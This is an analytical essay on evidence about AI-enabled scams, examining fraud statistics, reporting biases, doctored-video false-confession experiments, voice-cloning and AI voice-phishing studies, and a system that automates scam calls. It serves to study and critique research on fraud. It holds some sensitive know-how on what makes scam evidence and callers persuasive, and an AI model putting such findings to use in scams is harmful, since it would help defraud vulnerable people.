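*AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?*, an article from AARP, the US organization for older people, cites a December 2025 study by Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. The lab analysed 531,000 fraud reports from AARP's helpline and the BBB's Scam Tracker, and found that scams that victims identified as AI-enabled increased 20-fold from 2023 to 2025.

AARP reports a 20-fold increase in AI-enabled scams but not the number in either year, so the increase could be from 10 to 200 or from 1,000 to 20,000. A study co-author told AARP that the increase aligns with the arrival of AI, but it also aligns with the public becoming aware of AI. If scammers had used AI equally often in both years, but the share of victims who recognized and mentioned it had risen from 1% to 20%, the reports would show the same increase.

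The study's other figures are consistent with the FBI's account of distress scams. In 2025 the helpline received about 20,400 reports of scammers impersonating businesses or government agencies, and only 700 of scammers impersonating relatives. These counts don't depend on whether people recognized AI, though people may be more ashamed to report a scammer who posed as their grandson than one who posed as a parcel company.

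Even an accurate count of AI scams would not show whether people had become more likely to fall for them. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how the share of Americans who lose money after exposure to a deepfake investment scam changed between 2024 and 2025. Complaints about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000. The researchers judged that exposure had probably risen too, but they could not measure it, so they labelled the trend unclassifiable. Their best guess is that exposure grew faster than harm, which would mean that each attempt became less likely to succeed even as the number of victims rose.

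### What the share of victims leaves out

Suppose the police interview everyone who paid in a scam and find that a quarter of them had seen a deepfake. To learn how much the deepfake raised the chance that someone would pay, they would also need to know how many of the people who refused had seen it. In the invented example below, scammers approach 10,000 people with the same story. Of these, 2,000 pay, and 500 of the payers saw a deepfake. The rows differ only in how many of the refusers saw it.

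| Refusers who saw the deepfake | Compliance among all who saw it | Compliance among all who did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 of 8,000 (9%) | 500 of 1,250 (40%) | 1,500 of 8,750 (17%) | +23 points |
| 2,000 of 8,000 (25%) | 500 of 2,500 (20%) | 1,500 of 7,500 (20%) | 0 |
| 4,500 of 8,000 (56%) | 500 of 5,000 (10%) | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | −20 points |

Victims would tell the police the same thing in all three cases, even though in the first case people who saw the deepfake paid more than twice as often as people who didn't, and in the last case they paid only a third as often.

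To put this generally, let *v* be the share of victims who saw the evidence, *r* the share of refusers who saw it, and *c* the overall compliance rate. Then:

compliance with the evidence = *vc* / [*vc* + *r*(1 − *c*)]

compliance without it = (1 − *v*)*c* / [(1 − *v*)*c* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)]

The difference between the two is positive if *v* is larger than *r*, but calculating its size requires all three numbers, and interviews with victims provide only *v*. Even with all three, the difference equals the added effect only if the people who saw the deepfake were otherwise like those who didn't. They may not be, since a scammer might send a fake only to targets who ask for proof.

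A survey like the one from 2019 could estimate *r* fairly cheaply by asking both victims and non-victims whether the scammer had shown them a document, picture or recording. The non-victims would still be people who had reported a scam, and reporting introduces its own problems.

### How reporting distorts the comparison

In the middle row of the table, the deepfake makes no difference. If researchers had only the complaints to work from, three biases would affect what they saw.

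People who lose more money are more likely to complain. If victims of this scam who saw the deepfake lost more than those who didn't, perhaps 10% of them complain, compared with 4% of the others. That would mean 50 complaints from the 500 victims who saw it and 60 from the 1,500 who didn't.

People who refuse a scam rarely complain, and those who refuse after seeing a deepfake may be even less likely to, since many will have dismissed it as another bad advert. Suppose 0.5% of the 2,000 people who saw the deepfake and refused file a complaint, along with 1% of the 6,000 who refused without seeing it. That adds 10 complaints from the first group and 60 from the second.

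Finally, victims may not know that the video was faked with AI, and the researchers can only sort complaints by whether they mention AI. All 10 people who refused probably mention it, because they refused after spotting the fake, but perhaps only 10 of the 50 victims do.

| Who is in the data | Paid, among those counted as seeing the deepfake | Paid, among the rest | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
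| All 10,000 targets | 500 of 2,500 (20%) | 1,500 of 7,500 (20%) | 0 |
| Everyone who complains | 50 of 60 (83%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | +33 points |
| Complaints sorted by mention of AI, 10 victims recognize it | 10 of 20 (50%) | 100 of 160 (62.5%) | −12.5 points |
| Complaints sorted by mention of AI, 20 victims recognize it | 20 of 30 (67%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | +7 points |

The first two biases make an effect of zero look large and positive. Adding the third makes it look negative, and a modest change in how many victims recognize AI makes it look positive again. Collecting more complaints would not correct these errors, because they come from who complains and what those people know.

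Real data suggest that all three biases are substantial. Mengesha and colleagues cite an estimate, from surveys conducted between 2005 and 2017, that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a BBB or a government body. Respondents to the 2019 survey had a median loss of $600, compared with $152 in the BBB's own report on Scam Tracker for 2018. DeLiema and colleagues suspect that people who had lost more were keener to tell their story in the survey, and the same motive could easily affect who complains in the first place. Winters (2026), in testimony to the Senate Aging Committee, put the true cost of online scams in 2025 at up to $148 billion, which would mean that as little as 14% of the losses were reported to the FBI.

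Whether victims recognize fake evidence as AI-generated is harder to measure. *Older Australians face rising scam losses as AI fuels fraud*, in Insurance Business, describes a survey in which 38% of older Australians said they had come across AI-generated images, videos or news articles that they initially believed were real, and another 31% were unsure whether they had. Those answers concern AI content in general, but scam victims presumably face the same difficulty. Of the respondents who had lost money, 56% told a bank or other financial institution and 16% told no organization. Banks therefore seem to hear about far more cases than complaint websites do, and their records might be a better place to look for people who nearly paid and then stopped.

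### Security companies' surveys

Many of the most alarming statistics come from companies that sell protection against scams and so gain from alarm. That alone doesn't make their numbers wrong, but the companies also tend to use vague definitions and unstable samples. F-Secure's *US Scam Intelligence & Impacts Report 2026* (2026) states that 57% of scam victims lose money, more than triple the level of the year before. By comparison, reported losses in the FBI's data rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025. A tripling in one year more likely reflects a change in the questions or the respondents than in how people react to scams. It is also unclear why the other 43% count as victims if they lost no money.

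Other companies count the deepfakes they detect. Mengesha and colleagues list several such figures, including a fourfold increase in detected deepfakes worldwide from 2023 to 2024 and a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts against contact centres from 2024 to 2025. These counts can grow because a company has gained customers or improved its software. They also count attempts, so they are at best a rough guide to exposure and don't show whether the targets would have paid. Mengesha and colleagues judged them not directly relevant even for measuring exposure.

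## Being shown a fake video against being told it exists

Complaints and victims' memories can't show what a piece of fake evidence adds, because nobody decided at random who would see it. Experiments on false confessions do use random assignment. Psychologists run them because, as Nash and Wade explain, American interrogators may legally tell a suspect about incriminating evidence that does not exist. To find out how this affects innocent people, researchers accuse volunteers of the same thing, which none of them did, and vary the evidence. Some of these experiments compare people who watch a doctored video with people who are only told that a video exists. In the terms used for the grandmother's call, this comparison measures shown − claimed.

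These experiments differ from scams in that the volunteers, mostly students, dealt face to face with a university researcher they had good reason to trust. They were also accused of something in a situation they had just experienced, so they could check the accusation against their own memory. A grandmother targeted by a scam can't check from memory where her grandson was last night. The researchers also edited their videos by hand, so the results are evidence about how a convincing forgery affects people, but they don't show whether AI makes forgeries more convincing.

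### A quiz, a doctored clip and a confession

In each of two experiments, Nash and Wade told 15 students about a video and showed one to 15 others. In the first session, each student answered general-knowledge questions on a computer and bet play money on every answer. A green tick meant the student should take winnings from a pile called the bank, and a red cross meant they should pay money back. The experimenter started a video camera in plain view and left the room. The footage later confirmed that no student had taken money improperly.

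The students came back two or three hours later, after the researchers had doctored 10 to 20 seconds of the footage to make a correct answer look wrong. The experimenter told each student that the video showed them taking money after a wrong answer, and that this had spoiled both the student's data and the next participant's. The told group heard only this, while the shown group also watched the clip, twice if they wanted. The experimenter then asked the student to sign a handwritten confession. If the student refused, the experimenter asked once more.

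A signature measures compliance. To measure belief, the researchers sent students to a waiting room, where a colleague posing as another participant asked what had happened and secretly recorded the conversation. Two assessors who did not know each student's group read the transcripts. They recorded full internalization if the student said they had taken the money, and partial if the student said only that they might have.

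In the second experiment, the researchers made the accusation harder to believe by alleging three offences instead of one. They described both accusations to 20 other volunteers, who rated the chance of committing the alleged acts unknowingly at 3.30 out of 7 for one offence and 1.75 for three.

| Students out of 15 who... | One offence, told | One offence, shown | Three offences, told | Three offences, shown |
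|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 11 | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| Signed in the end | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Fully believed they had done it | 9 | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| Partly believed it | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

### Why the signatures came out equal

Watching the video made no difference to the final signatures, but nearly everyone in the told group signed, so the video could hardly have increased the number. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. In the first experiment, everyone in the told group signed, so no increase was possible. In the second, 14 of 15 students signed, so the video could have raised the rate by at most about 7 percentage points.

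The terms of the confession help explain why almost everyone signed. Students who signed lost the £6 fee, but those who refused had to see the professor in charge, and the experimenter warned that the professor would probably withhold the fee anyway. Refusing therefore meant an awkward meeting for a slim chance of getting £6. In a typical scam, by contrast, the target can keep their money by hanging up.

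The first request left more room for a difference between the groups. Across the two experiments, 29 of the 30 students who saw the video (97%) signed when first asked, compared with 23 of the 30 who only heard about it (77%), a gap of 20 points. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, gives a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Nash and Wade analysed the experiments separately and found no significant difference in either. With so few students, the true gap could plausibly be anything from a couple of points to nearly 40.

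A scammer would value the extra signatures on the first request, since a target who hesitates may call a relative. But in the laboratory, asking again worked almost as well as showing the video. Of the seven students who were only told about the video and didn't sign at first, six signed when the experimenter repeated the request.

### Belief without memory

The video had a clearer effect on belief, but in a different way in each experiment. With one offence, about equal numbers in the two groups fully believed the accusation, but all 15 students who saw the video believed it at least partly, compared with 10 of those who only heard about it. With three offences, many more of those who saw the video fully believed the accusation (11 against 2), but the gap in belief of any degree (13 against 9) was small enough to be chance. Nash and Wade's main test compares all three categories of belief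 at once, so it doesn't depend on which cut-off is chosen, and it was significant both times. Across both experiments, 28 of the 30 students who saw the video believed the accusation at least partly, compared with 19 of the 30 who did not see it.

The accusation was less plausible in the second experiment, but this hardly affected students who saw the video. Eleven of them fully believed it, compared with 10 in the first experiment. Among those who were only told the video existed, full belief fell from 9 to 2. Students seem to have needed to see the video only when the accusation was far-fetched. These were separate experiments, so other differences might explain the result, such as the slightly easier questions in the second. The result does fit a wider account of false confessions in *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*, according to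 which the more serious the alleged offence, the harder it is to get a suspect to accept that it could have happened.

Students who came to believe the accusation often had no memory of taking the money. When asked in the waiting room whether they remembered doing it, one student said, "No, but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear".

Belief that doesn't change whether people pay is of little use to a scammer who wants one quick payment. It could matter a lot in a scam that asks for money repeatedly, because someone who only gave in under pressure may reconsider the next day, while someone who is convinced may argue with a bank clerk who tries to stop the transfer. The experiments can't test this because the researchers told the students the truth before they left.

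### What the claim adds by itself

Nash and Wade told some students about the video without showing it to them. Many of these students said they would not have believed the accusation without the video, but people are poor judges of what would have changed their minds.

Unlike Nash and Wade's, other experiments include a group of people accused without any mention of evidence. Most of them are modeled on Kassin and Kiechel's *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996). In that study, 79 students typed characters that someone read aloud, and were told not to touch the ALT key because it would crash the computer. The researchers had programmed the computer to crash anyway, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. For some students, a colleague of the experimenter posed as a witness and claimed to have seen them do it. *Interview and interrogation methods and their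 effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share who signed a confession ranged from 35% among students who typed slowly and faced no witness to 100% among those who typed fast and faced one. The witness doesn't explain the whole difference, because typing fast also makes people less sure of which keys they pressed. In the group that typed fast and faced a witness, 65% later told another person that they had hit the key.

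Catlin and colleagues pooled 29 experiments on interrogation methods. Lying to innocent people about evidence, or bluffing about it, multiplied the odds of a false confession by about 3 compared with simply asking (an odds ratio of 2.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.59 to 5.59). The odds are the number who confess divided by the number who do not, and the same odds ratio means very different things depending on the starting rate:

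| Rate when simply asked | Rate with false evidence, if the odds ratio is 2.98 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 9 points |
| 20% | 43% | 23 points |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 95% | 98% | 3 points |

The true average may be lower than 3. Catlin and colleagues found signs that studies with unimpressive results had gone unpublished, and the direct and indirect comparisons behind the estimate did not agree well. Their category also combines claimed evidence, such as spoken testimony from fake witnesses, with shown evidence, such as the forged printout of their keystrokes that people saw in an experiment by Redlich and Goodman (2003).

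The purest test of claimed evidence is a bluff, in which the interrogator hints that evidence exists without describing what it shows. Perillo and Kassin (2011) found in three experiments that bluffing increased false confessions. Wilford and Wells (2018) found no effect when they told students that a camera had filmed the incident but nobody had watched the footage yet. A bluff may even reassure innocent people, because they expect the footage to clear them. The target of a scam doesn't have that reassurance if the claimed video is about somebody else.

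False evidence can fail completely when people are sure of the facts. Cole and colleagues accused 55 students of breaking a lamp and presented some of them with a fake eyewitness. Nobody confessed, with or without the witness. Most people know whether they have just broken a lamp, so a confession was much harder to get than in Nash and Wade's study.

### Signing to accuse somebody else

*Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?* (Wade, Green and Nash, 2010) compared the effects of no evidence, claimed evidence and shown evidence. Each of the 60 participants gambled beside a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. The experimenter later told a third of the participants only that the partner was suspected of cheating, told another third that a camera had caught the partner cheating, and showed the rest a clip doctored to show it. The experimenter then asked all of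 them to sign a statement that they had seen the partner cheat, which the university could use in disciplinary action against the partner.

This is a much bigger request than asking someone to confess to a mistake with play money. The participant had to vouch for something they had not seen, and another person would bear the consequences. The situation also resembles many scams more closely, because the story is about somebody else's conduct and the participant has only a vague idea of what happened.

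*Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts*, a University of Warwick press release about the experiment, reports that nearly 40% of those who saw the video signed at the first request and another 10% signed at the second. Of those who were only told about the video, 10% signed, compared with about 5% of those who heard of no video. If these last two figures also refer to the first request, the fake video added about 35 points, 5 from the claim that it existed and 30 from watching it. In a group of 20, however, 5 points is one person, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about the effect of the claim. The 30-point estimate is also imprecise. With 8 signatures out of 20 against 2 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 52 points.

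In the abstract, people who saw the video were three times as likely to sign as people in the other groups, a smaller gap than in the press release, where half against 10% would be five times. A later paper by the same laboratory reports that 28% of all participants signed, or 17 people out of 60. If 10 of them had seen the video, the other 7 came from the 40 people who had not. That is a rate of just under 18%, roughly a third of the video group's rate, which fits the abstract. The press release therefore probably left out people in the comparison groups who signed at the second request. On the final count, people who saw the video signed more often than the rest by about 32 percentage points.

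The signatures don't establish the press release's further claim that those who signed were prepared to believe the video over their own eyes. Some may have signed because the researcher plainly wanted them to, or because they trusted the footage and did not take the words "I saw" literally.

### A friendly experimenter

*Encouraging eyewitnesses to falsely corroborate allegations* (Wright, Nash and Wade, 2015) tested whether an experimenter's friendliness could have the same effect as a fake video. The researchers repeated the cheating-partner procedure with 72 students and staff. The experimenter began with about five minutes of warm small talk for half of them and stayed friendly throughout. She was curt with the other half and turned away if they tried to chat. Within each half, some participants only heard about the video and others also watched it.

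Wright and colleagues report overall rates and odds ratios but not the number of signatures in each group. The numbers below are the ones that fit those statistics, assuming equal groups of 18.

| Experimenter | When counted | Told only | Shown the video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly | First request | 1 (6%) | 8 (44%) | +39 points |
| Friendly | First request | 8 (44%) | 9 (50%) | +6 points |
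| Unfriendly | After both requests | 4 (22%) | 10 (56%) | +33 points |
| Friendly | After both requests | 10 (56%) | 14 (78%) | +22 points |

At the first request, the video made a large difference only when the experimenter was unfriendly. Five minutes of friendliness alone got as many signatures as the video alone. Wright and colleagues suggest that both make the accusation more credible. If so, someone who already trusts the speaker needs less proof. They are right to be cautious about this explanation, because after the second request the video increased compliance whether or not the experimenter was friendly, and the interaction between friendliness and evidence was no longer significant.

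If the first pattern held in scams, a forged video would add most when a stranger calls unexpectedly, and less in romance-baiting, where the target has been chatting with the scammer for weeks. Applying a laboratory result from 72 people to scams is a large extrapolation, though. The unfriendly condition is also a poor baseline, since few scammers are rude to their targets, and the experiment had no neutral condition.

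The researchers also replaced 21 people whose ratings of the experimenter did not match how she had tried to treat them. All but one came from the unfriendly condition, so the people who remained there had found her especially disagreeable. This probably exaggerates the effect of friendliness. It should distort the effect of the video less, because participants rated her before they heard about any cheating.

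### What makes a video convincing

The grandmother's video conveys more of the story as well as offering proof, which makes the effects of the two hard to tell apart. Nash, Wade and Brewer separated them in *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?*. They filmed 60 people copying simple actions performed by a research assistant. Two days later, each person watched clips that included two actions they had never seen or performed, such as saluting or clicking the fingers. One group saw doctored footage in which they appeared to be sitting across from the assistant as she performed the extra actions. A second group saw the same footage with their own half of the picture covered. A third saw a stranger perform the actions in a different room.

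People in all three groups became more inclined to believe they had performed the extra actions than actions that appeared in no clip. Seeing an action makes it feel familiar, and people can mistake that feeling for memory. But the effect was far larger in the group that saw themselves in the clip. The other two groups barely differed from each other, even though one of them saw the right person in the right room. The effect was larger because the footage seemed to place the viewer at the scene, which would make it count as evidence. The researchers acknowledge that seeing their own image may also have made the clip feel more familiar to participants.

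If this applies to scams, a clip of an unknown young man in a cell should have much less effect on a grandmother than one in which she recognizes her grandson. It also suggests that shown evidence worked in these experiments largely because it served as proof, though the researchers measured beliefs about trivial actions and did not ask anyone to do anything. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, another memory experiment, used the same kind of composite to show volunteers actions they had not performed.

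The evidence for still pictures is weaker. In a 2002 study that Nash and colleagues describe, Wade and others showed adults a doctored photo of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon. After repeated interviews, half described memories or mental images of a ride that never happened. But Garry and Wade (2005), in *Actually, a Picture is Worth Less than 45 Words*, found that a short written account of a false event produced more false memories than a doctored photograph. Wright's 2013 doctoral thesis, as summarized by Catlin and colleagues, found a similar pattern in confessions. People who received false evidence as text confessed most often, while those who received it as a photograph confessed no more often than people given no evidence.

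These results are compatible with the video experiments. A written account states what happened, whereas a photograph shows one moment and leaves the viewer to infer the rest. A doctored video combined with a spoken accusation gives the viewer both an image and an explanation. The results do count against the idea that seeing is believing. A scammer might gain more from a well-written forged letter than from a forged photo, and it isn't safe to assume that findings about one kind of evidence apply to another. Comparisons between kinds of evidence are uncommon. Farrugia (2025), in *False Confessions*, mapped 230 studies by what they varied and what they measured, and counted 11 instances in which researchers related the type of evidence to the rate of false confessions, compared with 54 for the type of participant.

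### Who is left to persuade

The doctored-video experiments look less contradictory if one concentrates on the people who refuse when they hear only the claim. In Wright and colleagues' final counts, 14 of 18 people refused the unfriendly experimenter when she only described the video, and 8 of 18 refused when she showed it. With the friendly experimenter the number fell from 8 to 4. In both conditions the video won over about half of those who would otherwise have held out. Writing *h* for that share:

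shown − claimed = *h* × (1 − claimed)

If *h* is one half, a video persuades half of the people whom the claim alone does not. It adds 40 percentage points when the claim alone persuades 20% of people, and 5 when the claim alone persuades 90%. A fake video can therefore have a small effect in one experiment and a large effect in another, even if it is equally convincing in both.

Fewer people usually comply with a demanding request on the claim alone, which leaves more for the video to persuade. That may be why the video increased signatures for accusing a partner but not, in the end, for confessing. This explanation is tentative, because the two kinds of experiment also differed in whose conduct was at issue and in what people lost by refusing. *h* will also change as the request becomes more demanding. A video might get $10,000 from someone who refused because the story sounded false, but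 not from someone who doesn't have the money. Showing evidence should matter most when the request is large enough to make people hesitate and they hesitate because they doubt the story.

The value of *h* in real scams could be well below one half. Wright and colleagues excluded and replaced eight people who voiced suspicion about the study, and Nash and Wade did the same with four in their second experiment. That is normal practice in deception research, because a participant who has seen through the set-up isn't reacting to it. In a scam, though, suspicious people are among the targets and many of them don't pay. If showing a forgery makes some people suspicious, removing them from the data hides that cost. Trust in the researcher pushes the same way, since few people expect a university to doctor its own footage. (Nash and Wade raise the question of whether reminding people about digital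 editing would protect them; a later section covers warnings.)

The forgeries were also unusually good. The researchers took genuine footage of the right people in the right room and changed one symbol on a screen. Among Nash and Wade's students who saw the clip and were suspicious, none suggested that anyone had altered it. AI could hardly have made that clip more persuasive. But a scammer seldom has real footage of the grandson at a police station to edit, and so has to invent the whole scene. Generative AI makes such scenes much easier to produce, but they have to convince someone who knows the grandson's face and voice.

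## Synthetic and cloned voices in scam calls

A scammer can use a synthetic voice on the phone to avoid hiring a human caller, or to imitate someone the target knows. Any fluent voice can replace a caller, and it serves only as a channel for the scammer's words. An imitated voice, such as a grandson's, is also shown evidence, like the doctored videos in the confession experiments, because the sound itself gives the target a reason to believe the story.

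Criminals can already buy generic voices. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover AI-powered vishing platform* describes a service for voice phishing (scams carried out by phone call or voice message) that comes with 23 stock voices in English, French and Spanish. Its users can play clips in these voices during a call to imitate a company's automated phone menu, whose voice nobody expects to recognize. Scammers can also clone the voice of someone the victim knows, such as a grandson in a family emergency call. The grandmother in the FTC's example has heard of such scams, but "it sounds just like him".

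To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give people the same script as a transcript, in an unfamiliar voice and in a clone of someone they know. Then:

clone − transcript = (unfamiliar voice − transcript) + (clone − unfamiliar voice)

The first bracket is the effect of the channel, and the second is the effect of the voice as evidence.

The subtraction is harder to interpret when the caller claims to be a relative, because an unfamiliar voice is evidence against the claim. A scammer without a clone of a grandson's voice might instead pose as his lawyer, whose voice the grandmother wouldn't expect to recognize. Comparing the clone with a stranger reading the grandson's lines would show what the voice adds to that script, but it would probably overstate what a scammer gains by having a clone. A stranger playing the lawyer would be the better comparison for measuring that gain.

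### Five scam calls and 4,100 listeners

Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, came closer to this design than most. They recruited 4,100 people representative of American adults who use the internet and randomly assigned them to 37 conditions. Each person heard one recording or read one transcript. The recordings came from human speakers and from six AI voice systems: Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's voice mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs. (Four of the eight authors Heiding and colleagues list work at Meta, which makes Llama.)

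Two of the five scam scenarios were routine account problems, one with a MasterCard and one with Gmail. The others were an appeal for a donation, a call involving the police and a grandmother, and a call from a sister in distress. Participants rated the caller on five-point scales and said whether they would do what the caller asked.

Across the five scenarios, 16.5% complied, but Heiding and colleagues count "unsure" answers as compliance along with "yes." This matters most for the family scenarios. Someone unsure about sending her sister money might send it, or might call her sister to check, which would end the scam. An alarming story could easily move people from "no" to "unsure" without making many more of them pay.

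The researchers compare the scenarios using odds ratios, with the MasterCard call as the baseline. The cloned sister call had a compliance rate of 36.1%, and its odds of compliance were 5.33 times those of the MasterCard call. Dividing its odds (0.361/0.639) by 5.33 gives odds of about 0.106 for the MasterCard call, which is a compliance rate of just under 10%. The other implied rates in the table are calculated the same way. They are approximate because the statistical model may have adjusted for other factors.

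| Scenario | Odds relative to the MasterCard call | Implied compliance | Reported compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasterCard | 1 | about 10% | |
| Gmail support | no significant difference | | |
| Donation | about 3 | about 24% | 32.6% with a human voice |
| Police and grandmother | 3.1 | about 25% | 24.1% with a human voice |
| Sister in distress | 5.33 | | 36.1% with a cloned voice |

### What else changed in the sister's call

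The MasterCard call is about an account, while the sister's call is about a frightened family member. People might well respond more to the sister even if they only read her words, so the table does not establish that a voice clone multiplies the odds of compliance by five.

The donation appeal suggests how much the story alone can affect compliance. It used the same five AI voice systems as the MasterCard call and didn't clone anyone's voice, yet its implied compliance rate was 14 percentage points higher, at about 24% compared with about 10%. The rate for the sister call was another 12 points higher, but that difference reflects both the family emergency and the cloned voice.

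The gap was even smaller for a human stranger asking for a donation, who got 32.6%, 3.5 points less than the cloned sister. If the 37 groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 111 people, and the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −9 to +16 points. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that the cloned sister did better than the human stranger.

A more basic problem is that participants had to imagine the caller was their sister, when the cloned voice belonged to a woman they had never met. They had no memory of the real voice to compare it with, so it could not prove the caller's identity. The experiment therefore tested the cloned voice as a channel for the story, although a real scammer telling that story would use the voice as evidence.

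Hearing a real relative's voice might have a much larger effect. A mother who recognizes her daughter crying may act before she has thought about scams, and no survey question is likely to reproduce that, so the 36.1% could be too low. But imagining a relative could also make compliance look too high. A participant who accepts that the voice is her sister's is treating the clone as perfect, and she risks no money by saying she would send it, though nearly two-thirds of the listeners still said no.

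### Does hearing the call matter?

Some participants read transcripts, so the study could have measured how hearing a voice, rather than reading the same words, affects compliance. Heiding and colleagues do not report that difference among their main findings. Any single pair of conditions would also have been too small to measure it well. With 111 people in each condition, an experiment has a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 10% to 24%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Pooling results across several scripts and voices would help detect smaller differences.

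The relevant findings leave open the possibility that an AI voice makes a scam less convincing. In 12 interviews that accompanied the survey, Heiding and colleagues found that several people became more suspicious because of how an AI caller sounded. The same conversation seemed less artificial to them in writing, where there were no odd pauses or flat intonation to notice. Twelve interviews can't establish how common this reaction is, but they are a reason not to assume that audio is necessarily more convincing than text.

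Listeners also rated the AI voices as less persuasive, trustworthy and human-like when the script was a scam than when it was neutral. Readers of transcripts reacted to scam scripts in a similar way. In neutral recordings, Sesame was the only system whose human-likeness ratings Heiding and colleagues could not statistically distinguish from those of a human speaker, though a cloned ElevenLabs voice also matched human speech.

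Participants also guessed whether the caller was an AI. They correctly identified AI voices 70.3% of the time, but human voices only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the scenario. This means they mistook human voices for AI between 54% and 76% of the time. Averaging the accuracy for the two kinds of voice gives 47% to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These listeners had become suspicious of callers in general and could barely tell the two kinds apart, much like the 22 people who heard scam scripts in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026). Experience with AI did not help. People who never used it recognized 54.4% of AI voices and people who used it often recognized 51.2%. (Both figures are well below 70.3%, so the researchers must have calculated them on a different basis, perhaps by including transcripts.)

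A scammer gains little from replacing an AI voice with a human one if listeners are equally suspicious of both, though that suspicion may not stop them from paying.

### Persuasive callers and the people who rate them

Persuasiveness predicted compliance better than any other rating, whether or not the listener thought the caller was human. Heiding and colleagues take this to suggest that a scam's content and delivery matter more than a flawless imitation of human speech.

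The ratings are weak evidence for this claim, though it may be true. As with the benefit ratings in the prize-letter experiments, the same person rated the caller and said whether she would comply, so someone who dislikes all phone calls from strangers would give low scores on both. All four ratings of the caller also rose and fell together, as they would if each partly reflected a general impression of the call.

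The researchers could reduce this problem with the data they have. They could randomly split each recording's listeners in half and test whether the average persuasiveness rating from one half predicts compliance in the other. The same person's mood could not then affect both numbers. The researchers still could not easily tell what made a recording persuasive, because the recordings differ in story as well as voice.

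The voice could still matter even if persuasiveness has a strong effect, because a natural voice might be one of the things that make a caller persuasive. A statistical model containing ratings of both naturalness and persuasiveness would then attribute the voice's effect to persuasiveness. The comparison between the MasterCard call and the donation appeal is better evidence that content matters, because the two used the same set of voices with different stories.

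### Voices the listener really knows

Very few experiments have used the voice of someone the listener knows. The one closest to a real scam is by Sharevski and three co-authors (2025), who recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends and staged a scam call in which a clone of one person's voice came from that person's number. The combination of voice and number was highly persuasive, and the paper's title quotes a participant's reaction, "You creep! It really worked!" Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*.

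The study supports the idea that a cloned voice can fool people who know the speaker well. It can't show how much the clone adds, because it had only 14 participants and the familiar voice came from a familiar number. Many people would answer a text message from their brother's number without hearing his voice. An experiment could separate the two effects by varying the voice and the number independently, so that some people get the clone from an unknown number and others get a text message from the trusted number.

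Kuch and colleagues tested whether listeners judged an animated character to be like a person they knew when it spoke in that person's cloned voice. In one study, 17 university students rated their lecturer from memory and then rated the character twice, once with the lecturer's cloned voice and once with an unfamiliar cloned voice. The other study did the same with 65 followers of two social media creators. The character's words and appearance stayed the same with each voice.

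The researchers measured how far each rating of the character was from the rating of the real person. With the lecturer's voice, the students' ratings moved closer for likability and agreeableness but not for competence or the other traits. Neither effect reappeared in the second study, where the ratings by the creators' followers moved closer only for extraversion (p = 0.041). That study tested eight outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If the voice had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in three. A familiar voice had no significant effect on trust, which only the second study measured.

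There are good reasons to doubt that this result, which would discourage scammers, carries over to phone calls. Nobody told the listeners that the character was the lecturer or the creator, or asked them for anything. They heard the character speak practice sentences or trivia for less than a minute, and the most common complaint was its stiff face. A scam caller has no visible face to spoil the effect, and claims to be the person. The scammer needs the target to believe that claim, whereas Kuch and colleagues studied whether personality carries over to somebody else.

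Their results are more useful for judging whether an imagined sister understates the effect of a real one. Many of the creators' followers recognized the voice but also noticed differences from the original. Kuch and colleagues point to earlier work showing that people remember familiar voices in detail and can notice small errors in rhythm, timing and accent. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that clones can sound as real as human recordings, but their listeners were hearing strangers. A clone that sounds human may still not convince parents that they are hearing their own daughter. Knowing her grandson's voice makes a grandmother more likely both to be moved by a clone of it and to notice that it is wrong, and no existing experiment shows which effect is larger. A bad phone line and a caller in tears would presumably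 help the scammer.

Other research concerns voices that resemble the listener's own. The University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026) summarizes work by Kimberly Hyun, who measured timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices with the same pitch and volume. Hyun analysed more than 7,000 pitches on the television programme *Shark Tank* and found that entrepreneurs did better when they sounded like the investors, though a shared background could explain this as well as timbre could. Four experiments with advertisements provide more convincing evidence, as people trusted voices more when they resembled their own.

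The university's summary describes such voices as ones that "sound like people we know and trust", which conflates a voice that resembles the customer's with one the customer recognizes. A salesman who sounds a bit like the customer is more agreeable to listen to, but his voice gives the customer no evidence. The finding suggests that scammers could benefit from choosing a voice to suit each target without impersonating anyone, but it doesn't show what happens when a target recognizes a relative's voice.

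### Live calls from an AI

Real scammers have to answer questions, which recordings can't do. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that an AI could manage a whole call. Its system, ViKing, converted a person's speech to text, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to compose a reply, and spoke it in a stock ElevenLabs voice. As of late 2026, that language model is several generations old.

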